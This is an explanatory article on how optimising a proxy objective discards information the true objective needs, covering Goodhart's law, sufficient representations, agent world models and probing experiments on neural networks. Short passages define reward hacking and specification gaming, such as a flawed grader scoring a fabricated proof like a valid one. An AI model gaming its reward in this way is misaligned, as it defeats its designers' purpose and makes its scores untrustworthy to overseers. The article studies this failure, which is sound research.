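# How optimising a proxy objective loses information that the true objective requires

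## What does it mean to lose information by optimising a proxy?

A proxy is a measurable quantity that people optimise in place of what they want. Schools try to raise exam marks because learning is hard to measure, and AI developers train systems towards scores that stand in for helpfulness or correctness. The true objective is what the designer wants, whether or not anyone can measure it. Optimising means searching among options for the one that gives the highest value of a chosen quantity, or adjusting a system step by step to raise that value. A proxy usually reflects only part of what the true objective depends on, and a hard enough search can damage even that part. Economists and social scientists were writing about this problem in the 1970s, and much of today's work on it concerns the training of AI.

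### Two coins

Information theory measures information in bits. One bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin flip, so seeing the result provides one bit of information. The mutual information between two quantities is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, on average. In symbols, I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X) is the initial uncertainty about X and H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains after learning Y. If X and Y are independent, their mutual information is zero.

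Suppose a world consists of two independent fair coin flips, A and B, and so holds two bits of information. A clerk records only A, which keeps one bit and loses the other. Whether the loss matters depends on what the clerk's employer wants to bet on. The record settles a bet on A, but it is useless for a bet on B, because the mutual information between A and B is zero and the employer would still win only half the time, as with a blind guess. The record is also useless for a bet on whether the two coins match. It holds half the information in that world but none about this question, since B is as likely to agree with A as to differ from it.

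A record can also hold only part of the information an objective requires. Suppose the bet is that both coins show heads, which happens one time in four. The uncertainty about the outcome is 0.81 bits. If A shows tails, the bet is lost, and if A shows heads, the odds are even, so the average uncertainty after reading the record is 0.5 bits. The record therefore provides 0.31 bits. Someone who must answer yes or no still gains nothing from it, because always answering "no" is right three times in four and no way of using A does better. The record does help someone who has to quote odds. Loss therefore depends on the objective, which includes how people will score the answer.

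No later work on the record can recover B. By the data processing inequality, if someone computes Z from Y alone, Z cannot carry more information about X than Y does, that is, I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y). Copying, averaging and running the record through a large neural network all count as computing. The only way to recover B is to look at the coins again, or at something else that depends on B.

The inequality sets only an upper limit, and people often fall well short of it. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) give an example in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on. In their example, an option's true quality follows a bell curve with variance 1, and its measured score is that quality plus or minus 10, with equal odds. An option of quality 0.8 might score 10.8, and a better one, of quality 1.5, might score −8.5. Picking the highest raw score therefore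 mostly selects for a lucky error. Yet the score still contains the information about quality. Quality rarely differs from its average by more than 3, so anyone who knows how the score is produced can tell which error occurred, subtract it and recover the quality almost exactly.

Three different situations call for different repairs. The clerk who never looked at B never recorded it, and needs a new measurement. A clerk who recorded both results and then burned the page with B on it has destroyed the information. A clerk who has both results on file but consults only A still has the information and does not use it, so the fault is in how the clerk reads the file.

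### What the optimising adds

People choose a proxy because it correlates with what they want, so A would be a useless proxy for B if the coins were independent. Suppose instead that the coins fall the same way nine times in ten. A now carries 0.53 bits of information about B. A person who wants B to show heads but can see only A looks through many pairs and keeps those in which A shows heads. B shows heads in 90% of the kept pairs, up from 50% before the selection. But A shows heads in all of them, so it no longer carries any information about which ones have B showing tails.

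Suppose the person instead turns every A coin to heads by hand. The proxy is again at its maximum and carries zero bits about B, but B still shows heads in half the pairs. Both methods lose the same number of bits, but only the earlier one made progress on the goal.

### Four places where the loss can occur

Information can be lost at four points in a trained AI system or in an organisation managed by targets. Evidence about one of these points is weak evidence about the others.

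The first is the reward signal, the score that training pushes upwards. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) describes how developers build this score from human ratings, another model's ratings or automatic checkers such as unit tests. The score combines many features of an answer, such as truthfulness, tone and safety, into one number, so different behaviours can get the same score. For example, a flawed grader may give a valid proof and a fabricated one equal marks. Similarly, a three-star restaurant rating can mean good food that arrives late or bad food that arrives on time, and a reader can't tell which from the stars alone.

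A trained system can also lose information in its learned representation, the internal summary of an input that it uses to compute its answer. Whether the loss matters depends on the task. In *Bayes-Sufficient Representations in Supervised Learning*, Sevetlidis (2026) objects to loose claims about keeping the "relevant" information and asks, "relevant for which prediction problem?" The paper's example has two inputs, which we can think of as two patients, with 0.55 and 0.95 probabilities of some condition. If the task is only to give a yes-or-no diagnosis and both kinds of error are equally bad, the best answer is yes for both, so the system can treat them as the same case without making its diagnoses worse. If the task is to report the probability, merging them discards a difference that no later step can recover.

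A third loss is that the score becomes a weaker guide to the goal among the options that survive selection. Suppose a firm interviews only applicants with top exam marks. The marks may have been an excellent guide to the whole pool, but the same marks will be of little use for choosing among the shortlisted applicants, because they differ by only a point or two and much of that difference may be luck.

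Finally, optimising a proxy can reduce the range of outputs. A radio station that plays only the songs with the highest average ratings ends up with a short playlist. Every song on it may be good, but listeners with other tastes have nothing to listen to, and the station stops learning how people would respond to the songs it dropped. Similarly, a language model can come to give nearly the same answer each time to a question it once answered in many ways.

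### Goodhart, Campbell and four kinds of failure

The best-known remark on this problem came from Charles Goodhart, an economist and long-time adviser at the Bank of England. In a paper on British monetary policy, which the Reserve Bank of Australia lists in the volumes from its July 1975 conference in Sydney, Goodhart wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". In an interview quoted in Radix UK's *Big data*, Goodhart said he was better known for "a throwaway line in a speech" than for hundreds of more serious articles.

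Goodhart was warning about real correlations, not accidental ones. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, illustrates this with wedding rings. Ring sales in April have a real connection to weddings in June and births a year or so later. A government that tried to slow population growth by restricting ring sales would still fail, because people can marry without a ring and have children without marrying. Steele quotes Goodhart's own reasoning that past relationships depended on the policy of the time, so nobody could count on them once the policy changed. The economist Robert Lucas made a similar argument about forecasting, but he allowed that a model that builds in how people will react to a new policy may still work after the change.

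Most people know Goodhart's law as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a ...". Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, credit Keith Hoskin with this rewording and Marilyn Strathern with popularising it. This version turns Goodhart's "tend to" into a certainty, which the mathematics does not support.

Donald Campbell, an American social scientist, stated a law similar to Goodhart's about social statistics. The more people use a quantitative indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will distort the process it is meant to monitor. Campbell gave the example of a teaching experiment in Texarkana, where contractors who were paid according to pupils' gains on a test taught the answers. His law thus covers damage to the teaching as well as to the test. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) note in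 *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* that Campbell's law arguably has a better claim to priority than Goodhart's.

Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as a collapse, under optimisation, of the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. They sort such effects by mechanism:

- Regressional: choosing the highest scores also chooses the luckiest errors, so the chosen options turn out worse than their scores suggest.
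- Extremal: the push for a high score carries the system into a region where the old relationship no longer holds, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds beyond its design limit.
- Causal: someone intervenes in a way that breaks or bypasses the connection between proxy and goal, like the person in Demski and Garrabrant's example who carries an umbrella to make it rain.
- Adversarial: other agents with aims of their own manipulate the proxy, like the people in a (possibly legendary) story from colonial India who bred cobras to collect the bounty on dead ones.

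Turning the A coins over by hand was a causal failure. Several mechanisms can operate at once, and Demski and Garrabrant suggest that they tend to appear in order as optimisation increases, with regressional effects first, then causal, extremal and adversarial ones. A designer who has dealt with the early ones may therefore still face the later ones.

Specification gaming, or reward hacking, describes behaviour that satisfies the stated objective in a way that defeats its purpose, as the Texarkana contractors' did. Usage varies on whether the true objective must get worse. Wang and colleagues' formal definition requires it to get worse as the proxy rises, but elsewhere they apply "reward hacking" to models that merely bypass the true objective. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, also counts exploits that raise the score without changing the quality of the work.

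### Goodhart effects without ignorance, and losses without harm

Goodhart's law and the loss of information overlap a good deal, but a proxy can fail even when nobody lacks any information. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that the causal kind of Goodhart's law requires no uncertainty and no misunderstanding. They give the example of a regulator who uses a model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills. Enough windmills in one area will slow the wind there and make the model inaccurate. Building them would change the relationship the model relies on even if the regulator had a perfect record of the wind and perfectly understood how windmills affect it.

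Losing information does not always do harm. Any single score omits nearly everything about the work it measures, but Wahi argues that this compression alone does not prove that gaming must follow, since one number can preserve the whole ordering that a task needs. Even a score that is wrong in every case can be harmless. For example, an examiner who gives every candidate ten marks too many still picks the right winner.

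Majka and El-Mhamdi make a related point about selection. They treat the proxy as the goal plus an error, raise the threshold that an option's score must pass, and track both the average value of the goal and its correlation with the score among the options that remain. In what they call the strong Goodhart case, this average falls to its minimum, and in the weak case it stays short of its maximum. If there is no Goodhart effect, the average rises to its maximum and the score remains informative. They add a benign case, in which the correlation fades to zero but the average still rises towards its maximum. This happens, for instance, when goal and error both follow bell curves and the goal varies more than the error. The score is then still reliable for finding a good option, but less and less useful for ranking the remaining options against one another.

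## What can a system forget and still score perfectly on the proxy?

A system can score perfectly on a proxy while its representation leaves out most of the input. It only has to keep the information it needs to give the answers the proxy rewards. If the true objective depends on a distinction that doesn't affect the proxy score, a perfect score is no evidence that the system still represents that distinction.

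### What one scoring rule requires

A loss function penalises wrong answers, so a lower loss is better. Sevetlidis works out what a representation must contain for one fixed task and one fixed loss function. Let X be the input, Y the outcome to predict and h(X) the representation. Each input x has a best action a*(x), the answer with the lowest expected loss given the probabilities of the possible outcomes. A representation is sufficient if some rule that uses only h(X) always gives a best action.

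Suppose every input has just one best action. By the main theorem, h(X) is then sufficient if and only if a*(X) = c(h(X)) for some function c. A sufficient representation may therefore merge two inputs (h(x) = h(x′)) only if they have the same best action (a*(x) = a*(x′)). This is because any rule that reaches the lowest possible loss has to agree with a*, except on inputs of probability zero, so a rule based on h(X) can reach that loss only if h(X) determines a*(X).

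A system can merge more inputs when some have tied best answers. If "a" and "b" are tied for one input and only "a" is best for another, the system can merge the two and answer "a" to both. But one answer has to be best for every input in the merged group. If the best answers to three inputs are "a or b", "b or c" and "a or c", the system can merge any two of them but not all three, because no answer is best for all three.

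The two patients with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.95 can therefore share a representation for a yes-or-no diagnosis but not for a forecast. A forecast's log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to what happened. Suppose the two patients are equally common. A system that separates them forecasts 0.55 and 0.95, and its average log loss is 0.443. A system that has merged them can do no better than forecast 0.75 for both, and its average log loss is 0.562.

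Sevetlidis's calculation has ten kinds of case. The probability of "yes" is 0.55, 0.65, 0.75, 0.85 or 0.95 in five of them, and 0.45, 0.35, 0.25, 0.15 or 0.05 in the other five. A representation that records only whether the probability is above or below one half has a log loss of 0.5623, while one that separates all ten kinds has a log loss of 0.5038. The best yes-or-no predictions from each are equally accurate. The gap of 0.0585 nats, or 0.084 bits, is exactly the information about the outcome that the coarser representation lacks.

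The same merger can make even a yes-or-no decision worse if one error becomes more harmful relative to the other. Suppose "yes" now means treating the patient, and a needless treatment does four times as much harm as a missed one. Treatment is then right only above a probability of 0.8, so a doctor who can tell the two patients apart treats only the second. Counting a missed treatment as 1, the expected harm is 0.55 for the first patient, who goes untreated, and 4 × 0.05 = 0.2 for the second, or 0.375 on average. A doctor with only the merged record should treat neither, which doubles the average harm to 0.75.

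The table gives Sevetlidis's results for some common loss functions.

| Loss function | Best answer | Two inputs may merge if they share |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-one loss (every error costs the same) | The most likely class | The most likely class |
| Squared error | The average outcome for that input | That average |
| Brier loss (squared error of a yes-or-no forecast) | The probability of "yes" | That probability |
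| Log loss | The probability of each class | The whole set of probabilities |
| Any other strictly proper scoring rule (one that only honest forecasts optimise) | The full distribution of outcomes | The full distribution |

The probabilities of all the possible results determine the best action under any loss function on the same outcome. Training a system to forecast probabilities is therefore safer than training it to classify when nobody knows how people will use its answers. But this protects only against a change in the loss function. A representation ideal for forecasting whether a patient has a disease may contain nothing about whether the patient would tolerate a drug, because that is a different outcome.

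### What several goals require together

Most systems have to serve more than one task, some of which arrive after training. *Beyond Task Success* (Meng, Austin and Achim, 2026) gives the example of a model that learns to recognise targets in radar images and later has to detect changes in a scene. The paper considers a family of tasks in which every input has one right answer per task, and groups two inputs together if every task has the same answer for both. These groups form the coarsest representation that is sufficient for the whole family.

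Adding a task to the family can therefore split groups but never join them, so a larger family needs a representation at least as fine as the smaller one did. If a representation merges two inputs that the family separates, at least one task has different right answers for them, and no rule that uses only the representation can get both right.

With the two independent coins, a system can answer "does A show heads?" by sorting the four possible outcomes into two groups, and the same is true of "do the coins match?". To answer both questions, it must distinguish all four outcomes, because A and the match together determine B. It can then also answer "does B show heads?", even if nobody trained it on that question. A wide enough set of proxies can therefore make a system keep the information that a true objective requires, even if none of the proxies measures that objective.

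The same paper gives the smallest error rate that a merger allows. Within each merged group, a system does best by giving the most common right answer, and it is wrong in the remaining cases. The error rate is therefore at least E[1 − max Pr(answer | h(X))], where the maximum is over the possible answers. If the system records only coin A and is asked about coin B, this minimum is 50% when the coins are independent and 10% when they agree nine times in ten. The minimum is zero if all the inputs that occur in each group have the same answer, so a test set that leaves out the inputs with other answers will not reveal the loss.

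A system can keep a distinction in a form that a later user cannot read. Suppose a clerk writes 1 for heads on some days and 0 for heads on others, without noting which code applies. Anyone who knows each day's code can recover the results, but no fixed rule can read the whole file. Meng and colleagues prove that one rule can serve a task exactly when no two inputs with different right answers can be written the same way, even under different codes. A mixture of codes like the clerk's leaves the information present but unusable until someone supplies the code, which requires no new measurements.

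One could also ask for a representation that is good for every decision anyone might make. David Blackwell, an American statistician, compared sources of information on this basis in the early 1950s. He counted one source as more informative than another only if it does at least as well for every loss function, every set of prior beliefs and every set of available actions. He proved that this happens exactly when someone could produce the second source from the first by adding noise or dropping detail, without observing the world again.

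Many pairs of sources have no ranking in this sense. A record of coin A carries 1 bit, and a record of whether both coins show heads carries 0.81 bits. The first is better for a bet on A and the second is better for a bet on two heads, so a designer cannot decide which to keep by counting bits. Sevetlidis contrasts Blackwell's question, which covers all decisions, with the narrower question of what a single decision needs. A designer with a proxy and a vague true objective usually has to keep enough information for more than one decision, but not for all of them.

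### Why would a system forget anything?

These theorems allow a system to forget information but don't require it to. An exact copy of the input is sufficient for every task, and a sufficient representation remains sufficient when irrelevant detail is added. In Sevetlidis's ten-case calculation, the minimal representation for yes-or-no answers holds 1 bit and the minimal one for forecasting holds 3.3 bits. A third representation also stores an irrelevant label with seven possible values, for a total of 6.1 bits. All three allow the best possible yes-or-no accuracy, so a perfect score on that proxy doesn't show which one a system has.

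Limited data slightly favours representations that omit irrelevant information. Sevetlidis fitted simple predictors to these representations using 10,000 examples. Including the irrelevant label raised the log loss from 0.5043 to 0.5073, because the predictor had to estimate 70 probabilities instead of 10.

Limited capacity adds much more. The usual way to express it is the information bottleneck, which Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek introduced in 1999. If V is the target that training rewards, Z is the representation and R is a budget in bits, the problem is to

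maximise I(Z;V) subject to I(X;Z) ≤ R.

When the bit budget is too small to hold everything, storing information irrelevant to V leaves fewer bits for what matters to V. The best representation for V therefore leaves out the irrelevant information, however much the true objective needs it. A large enough budget removes this pressure, unless the designers also penalise the system for each bit it uses.

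Compression is attractive because the last bits often add little information about the outcome. In the ten-case example, identifying the exact case takes 3.3 bits and provides only 0.27 bits about the outcome. Knowing which side of one half the case falls on takes one of those 3.3 bits and provides 0.19. The other 2.3 bits together add 0.08, so a system short of capacity would discard them first, even if a later task depended entirely on them.

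Stiles and Wornell (2026) analyse how a tight bit limit affects later tasks. They compare a "generalist" objective, which trains a system to reconstruct the whole input, with a "specialist" one, which trains it to reconstruct only certain features. In their model, the input consists of d independent, normally distributed quantities. The generalist spreads its R bits evenly over all d quantities, and the specialist spreads the same number over its chosen k. If d is 16, k is 4 and R is 16, the specialist uses 4 bits for each chosen quantity and reduces the uncertainty (variance) about it to 1/256 of its original value, but learns nothing about the other twelve. The generalist uses 1 bit for each quantity and leaves a quarter of the variance in all sixteen.

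They prove that the specialist is better at low budgets and worse at high ones if the features it covers matter more to the later tasks, on average, than the input as a whole, and if it omits something those tasks need. As the budget grows, the generalist's error falls towards zero, but the specialist's levels off at the error caused by what it omitted. A narrow proxy can thus be the right choice when the budget is small, even for someone who cares about other tasks.

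The pattern also appeared in an experiment on photographs of celebrities' faces. The specialist learned to predict five attributes, including an open mouth and wavy hair, and was evaluated on four others, including smiling and eyeglasses. The generalist overtook the specialist at about 16.8 bits with one compression method and at 21.2 bits with another. Stiles and Wornell also tried other training objectives. Of 28 pairs of objectives, 9 reversed in ranking between the smallest and largest budgets under the first method, and 13 did under the second.

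Even a system that trains on exactly the right mixture of tasks may have to change its priorities as its budget of bits grows. Stiles and Wornell give an example with two tasks. The common task makes up 255 of every 256 cases and needs moderate precision, while the rare one allows very fine predictions. With 8 bits, the best representation ignores the rare task completely. Beyond about 24 bits, it gives the rare task the larger share, because more bits would barely improve the common one. A single training target of the usual bell-curve kind fixes one order of priority for all budgets, so it must get the order wrong at either 8 or 32 bits, and at that budget its loss is more than 5.67 times the minimum. When Stiles and Wornell trained a network on simple drawings, with horizontal position as the common task and vertical position as the rare one, the order reversed near 5.3 bits, close to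 where the theory predicted.

Some mixtures of tasks don't have this problem. If the signal in each task is at most twice as strong as the noise, a single fixed target built from the weighted average of the tasks stays within 16% of the best loss at every budget. But the designer must know all the tasks to build that target, and a designer who knew them all would have less need for a proxy.

These results give little evidence about how often real systems face such pressure. The theorems assume bell curves, and the budget is measured in bits kept about each input, not in network size or computing power. The face experiment only compressed the features of an already trained network.

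### Representations for agents

Actions change what happens next, which makes it harder to tell which distinctions an agent needs. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. Some developers first train the agent's representation without any reward, hoping it will work for whatever reward comes later. *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?* (Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) examines three objectives for this first stage. In the formulas, Z is the representation of the current state, A is the action, and the subscripts mark time.

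- Forward information, I(Zₜ₊₁; Zₜ, Aₜ), rewards a representation that predicts the next one when combined with the action.
- State-only information, I(Zₜ₊ₖ; Zₜ), rewards a representation that predicts a later one without the action.
- Inverse information, I(Aₜ; Zₜ₊ₖ | Zₜ), rewards a pair of representations, now and later, from which one can tell what the agent did.

Their test of sufficiency is stricter than requiring merged states to share the same best action. A representation may merge two states only if, for every action, the best total reward the agent can expect afterwards is the same in both. This ensures that a standard learning method can find the best behaviour from the merged states. By this test, forward information is sufficient for every reward that depends on the state. An insufficient representation can still maximise either of the other two objectives.

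The counterexample for state-only information has four states, which we can picture as a west room, an east room, a yard with a prize and an empty yard. In the west room, the left door leads to the prize and the right door to the empty yard. In the east room, the doors are the other way round. From either yard, the agent's action decides which room it returns to.

Suppose the agent picks its actions at random while it collects data, so that it spends a quarter of its time in each place. Its current place then provides exactly 1 bit about the next one, which is whether it will be a room or a yard. A representation that merges the two rooms still provides that 1 bit, so it gets the same top score on the state-only objective as the full representation. But in the merged room, the agent cannot tell which door leads to the prize, so it reaches the prize half the time and gets a return of 0.5 instead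 of the possible 1.0.

Forward information would have ruled out the merger. When the action is included, the full representation provides 2 bits about the next place, enough to predict it exactly, while the merged one provides only 1 bit.

In a similar example, using inverse information as the objective halves the return, and requiring the representation to predict the current reward as well does not help. Inverse information only requires the representation to reveal the agent's actions, so the representation can omit things the agent does not control. Rakelly and colleagues give the example of a car waiting at a stoplight. The car does not control the colour of the light, so the representation may leave the colour out, and the car may then drive through a red light.

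They checked this in a simple video game in which a paddle catches falling fruit. They trained each representation on 50,000 random moves, froze it, and then trained an agent on top. The inverse representation recorded the fruit's position poorly, and its agent learned more slowly and ended with a lower score. In a second version, the paddle had a gripper that had to be open to catch the fruit. There, the state-only representation predicted whether the gripper was open about as well as chance, and its agent could only move under the fruit and open or close the gripper at random. The forward-information representation worked in both versions. Adding random coloured circles to the background widened the gaps, because a representation may record the circles instead of the fruit if its objective does not require the fruit.

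However, a representation that maximises forward information has to keep everything predictable about the state, relevant or not. Rakelly and colleagues suspect that no smaller representation would work for every reward. Maximising forward information still allows the representation to drop unpredictable noise. Huang (2026), in *VJEPA*, similarly proves that a representation trained to predict later representations, without reconstructing pixels, can be enough for optimal control.

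Other researchers do the opposite and keep only what a chosen set of uses requires. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) applies this to models that an agent uses to plan. Such a model predicts the reward and the next state, which the agent combines into an estimate of how good its position is. Two models are value equivalent if they lead to the same updated estimates for every policy (way of choosing actions) in a given set and every function in a given set of functions that assign values to states.

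Suppose an action leads to a state worth 0 or a state worth 10 with equal odds, and a model always predicts a state worth 5. The model is as good as the truth for an agent that cares only about the average, but useless for one that needs at least 8, because it predicts no chance of success when the real chance is one half. Requiring a model to give correct values for more policies or value functions can only shrink the set of models that qualify, much as adding tasks refines the representation in Meng and colleagues' theorem. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) reports that models trained only to meet such requirements can be more efficient, outperforming general models of the environment at equal capacity.

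A third approach uses no reward but still lets the agent act. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach, 2026) studies agents that maximise empowerment, which measures how many different outcomes an agent can reliably bring about. The agent learns a set of skills, trying to maximise the mutual information between the skill it used and the state that followed.

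The paper divides the state into three parts: what the agent can control, what it cannot control but which affects what it can do (such as a door that opens on a timer), and everything else. It proves that the most economical representations for this objective omit the third part. In some environments, the learned representations also lose information from the first two. One of these representations keeps everything in the first two parts if the relevant part of the world changes without randomness and, for any two outcomes, there is some starting point from which the agent can reach either in a fixed number of steps.

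When these conditions hold, the representation supports any reward that depends only on control-relevant features. Bastankhah and colleagues point out that methods built around a particular reward are less general, since they may drop a feature that the next reward depends on. But a true objective can depend on things that do not affect what an agent can do. For example, the representation omits a red light that brings a penalty but does not change how the car moves.

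### Agents that can pursue many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that the more goals an agent must be good at, the less it can forget. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that "world model" has several meanings, and some people use it for video generators or learned simulators. Here it means a set of estimates of how likely each action is to lead from any one state to any other.

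The theorem covers agents that accept goals made up of a sequence of steps, up to n of them, or a choice between such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible, where δ is its failure rate. From the agent's choices alone, one can then estimate any transition probability P with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

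The method gives the agent choices between two goals. Suppose pressing a button turns on a light 30% of the time. The agent can aim for either at most k lights in 100 presses or more than k, and its first move shows which goal it has picked. A competent agent picks "more than k" when k is small and switches to "at most k" when k is near 30. Someone who repeats the choice for each k can infer the 30% from the point where the agent switches. To make these choices well, the agent's policy must somehow reflect that probability.

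The bound also allows such an agent to miss rare events. With n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.075 for an event with a probability of one half, and at most 0.015 for an event with a probability of 1 in 100. The second limit is larger than the probability itself, so the agent's estimate could be zero. A rare accident can therefore be missing from the world model of an agent that is good at many goals. If the true objective includes avoiding that accident, general competence is not enough to show that the agent can foresee it.

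Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be optimal at every goal about the next state while its policy reveals nothing about the transition probabilities. A proxy that scores each step separately therefore does not guarantee that the policy contains this information. However, in an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error even though the agents failed completely at some goals.

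The theorem shows that the policy contains the information, but not that the agent plans with it. It also assumes that the agent observes the full state of its environment and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions for agents with a failure rate below one half. The paper also shows that, for agents that do not act at random, goals with just two alternatives are enough, which greatly reduces the number of goals an agent must handle.

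The result extends to partial observation only if the goals refer to the real state of the world, so that an agent may reach a goal without being able to tell that it has. In a world where every state looks the same, for example, an agent can be optimal at all goals that refer only to observations and still hold no information about how the world works. Many proxies are goals of this kind, because they reward what a sensor or a grader records.

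## Do trained neural networks discard what the true objective needs?

Training on a proxy often makes other information harder to read from a network's representation, but it seldom removes all of it. The theorems about sufficient representations allow a network to discard this information but don't require it to, so only experiments can show whether it does. Most experiments so far use small image classifiers, so they are weaker evidence about language models. The losses are largest when the representation is narrow and the training labels are coarse. Many apparent losses shrink once researchers have enough labelled examples to learn how to read the representation.

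### How a probe works

Suppose researchers want to know whether a network that learned to recognise families of animals also represents their species. They freeze the network's weights, run photographs of known species through it, and record its representation of each photograph, which is a list of numbers. They then train a small model, called a probe, to predict the species from these lists, and measure its accuracy on new photographs. Most probes are linear, meaning they compute a weighted sum of the numbers for each possible answer and pick the answer with the highest sum.

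If the probe beats chance on new photographs, the representation contains information about species, because the probe's only access to the photograph is through the representation. Researchers can check the procedure by shuffling the species labels before they train the probe, which should reduce its accuracy to chance. They can also probe a network with random weights, because even random processing passes on some of the input.

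A failed probe is inconclusive. Sevetlidis lists several explanations besides missing information: the probe may be too simple, it may have too few examples, or its training may have gone wrong. Meng and colleagues illustrate the first with two fair coins. A representation that records both coins, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails, contains the full outcome, yet a linear probe that predicts whether the coins match is right at most three times in four, because no straight line separates (0,0) and (1,1) from (0,1) and (1,0). A representation that records only whether the coins match holds half as much information, but a linear probe reads the answer from it perfectly. A higher probe score therefore does not show that a representation contains more information overall.

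### What coarse labels do to a representation

Sevetlidis also used the ten kinds of case, with probabilities of "yes" from 0.05 to 0.95, to test trained networks. Each case combines a class (whether "yes" or "no" is more likely) with one of five strengths (how far the probability is from one half). Sevetlidis trained the networks on lists of noisy numbers that contained a strong signal for the class and a weaker one for the strength. Some networks had to predict only the class, and others had to predict the probability. Their representations were either narrow or wide. The table gives the average accuracy of probes over 30 random starts.

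| Network | Class | Strength | Probability level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, trained on the class | 1.000 | 0.200 | 0.212 |
| Wide, trained on the class | 1.000 | 0.313 | 0.373 |
| Narrow, trained on the probability | 0.999 | 0.276 | 0.477 |
| Wide, trained on the probability | 1.000 | 0.476 | 0.576 |
| Wide, random weights | 0.860 | 0.347 | 0.317 |

A probe could recover the strength from the narrow classifier only at chance, one in five. Its accuracy on the probability level was 0.212, hardly better than the 0.20 expected from knowing the class and guessing the strength. Training on probabilities at the same width raised accuracy on the probability level to 0.477. Widening the classifier raised it from 0.212 to 0.373, although the classifier's objective did not reward the extra information. Even so, a probe read the strength slightly better from the network with random weights than from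 the wide classifier, so training on the class had made the strength harder to read even in a network with room to keep it.

For the narrow network trained on probabilities, the strength probe's accuracy in the table understates how much information about strength the network retains. The strength probe is right only 27.6% of the time, but the level probe is right 47.7% of the time. Because the level determines the strength, the strength can be read correctly at least 47.7% of the time. The strength probe probably does worse because each strength corresponds to two probabilities on opposite sides of one half, such as 0.05 and 0.95, which a simple probe cannot easily group together.

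A probe that estimated the probability as a number from the narrow classifier's representation explained 71.5% of the variance. The class alone explains about 76%, so the probe's score isn't evidence that the representation contains the strength.

Sevetlidis found a similar pattern in photographs from iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife observations. Biologists group species into genera and genera into families, so a species label determines the genus and family labels. The experiment used 277 species from 106 genera and 40 families, with 30 training images per species. Every network started as a copy of ResNet-18, an image network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Sevetlidis trained each copy on family, genus or species labels, with a representation of 512 numbers (wide) or 64 (narrow), and then used linear probes to read all three labels from the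 representation.

| Network | Family | Genus | Species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched after ImageNet | 0.746 | 0.624 | 0.462 |
| Wide, trained on families | 0.789 | 0.618 | 0.429 |
| Narrow, trained on families | 0.823 | 0.517 | 0.315 |
| Wide, trained on genera | 0.772 | 0.699 | 0.491 |
| Wide, trained on species | 0.781 | 0.677 | 0.542 |
| Narrow, trained on species | 0.769 | 0.666 | 0.515 |

Training on family labels made families easier to read from the network and species harder to read. The wide network lost little species accuracy, but the narrow one lost about a third of the original accuracy. With family labels, species accuracy was 0.113 higher in the wide network than in the narrow one. Training on species labels instead raised it by 0.114 in the wide network and 0.200 in the narrow one, so the objective matters most when the network is narrow. Small size alone cannot explain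 the narrow network's accuracy of 0.315 with family labels, because a network with the same 64 numbers reached 0.515 when trained on species.

Even the narrow family network kept some information about species, which its labels did not require. When Sevetlidis restricted the probe's choices to species in the correct family, it was right 36.6% of the time, compared with about 14% for guessing. Training on genera raised species accuracy above that of the untouched network, so a proxy can help without matching the goal exactly.

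### Equal scores, unequal reuse

Meng and colleagues tested whether networks with the same proxy score are equally useful for later tasks. They trained some networks only on a source task, and trained others on the same task while also requiring them to keep a chosen set of distinctions readable. The researchers then removed each network's output layer, froze the rest and fitted a new rule to the representation. They call the accuracy of the new rule "reuse".

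On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, nine pairs of networks differed by an average of only 0.0036 on the source task. On the new task, with 1 to 16 labelled examples of each kind, the networks that had kept the chosen distinctions did better by 0.1718.

In a separate experiment with computer-generated images of simple shapes, more labels closed most of such a gap. Keeping the distinctions improved reuse by 0.1715 with few labelled examples, but by only 0.0241 with full supervision (95% confidence interval −0.0260 to 0.0992). The ordinary networks had therefore kept much of the information they seemed to lack, but it took more examples to read. They may still have lost some, since the interval includes gains of almost 0.1.

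The new tasks in that experiment depended on the distinctions the researchers had chosen to keep. On 1,004 other tasks, the networks that kept those distinctions did slightly worse than ordinary networks, by 0.0370 with few examples and 0.0028 with full supervision. All the networks had perfect scores on the source task. Keeping the wrong information can do far more harm. In another comparison, ordinary networks scored about 0.65 when reused with few examples, and networks that kept the useful distinctions scored about 0.84, but networks that also had to learn random labels scored only about 0.25.

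Meng and colleagues also varied how much detail an extra training target required. CIFAR-100 groups its categories into broad classes of five, and the target required networks to tell apart none, some or all of the five. Average accuracy on new tasks rose with each increase in detail, from 0.267 to 0.321 for one kind of network and from 0.281 to 0.326 for another. These gains are small, so the networks already held most of the information that the new tasks could use without the extra detail.

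Another test resembles the example of the clerk who keeps changing the code for heads and tails. The researchers took a frozen representation with a reuse score of 0.4096 and transformed its numbers in ways that anyone who knew the transformation could reverse. Applying the same transformation to every example barely changed the score (0.4099). The score fell to 0.3449 when they used two different transformations across the data, 0.2679 with four, and 0.1836 with eight. When the transformation varied from one example to the next, the score fell to 0.0154. Reversing the transformations restored it to exactly 0.4096.

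None of the useful information had been lost, although almost all of it seemed to be gone judging by the new rule's accuracy alone. The test shows how badly a failed probe can mislead. But because the researchers imposed these codes from outside, it doesn't estimate how often ordinary training produces codes like these.

### Neural collapse

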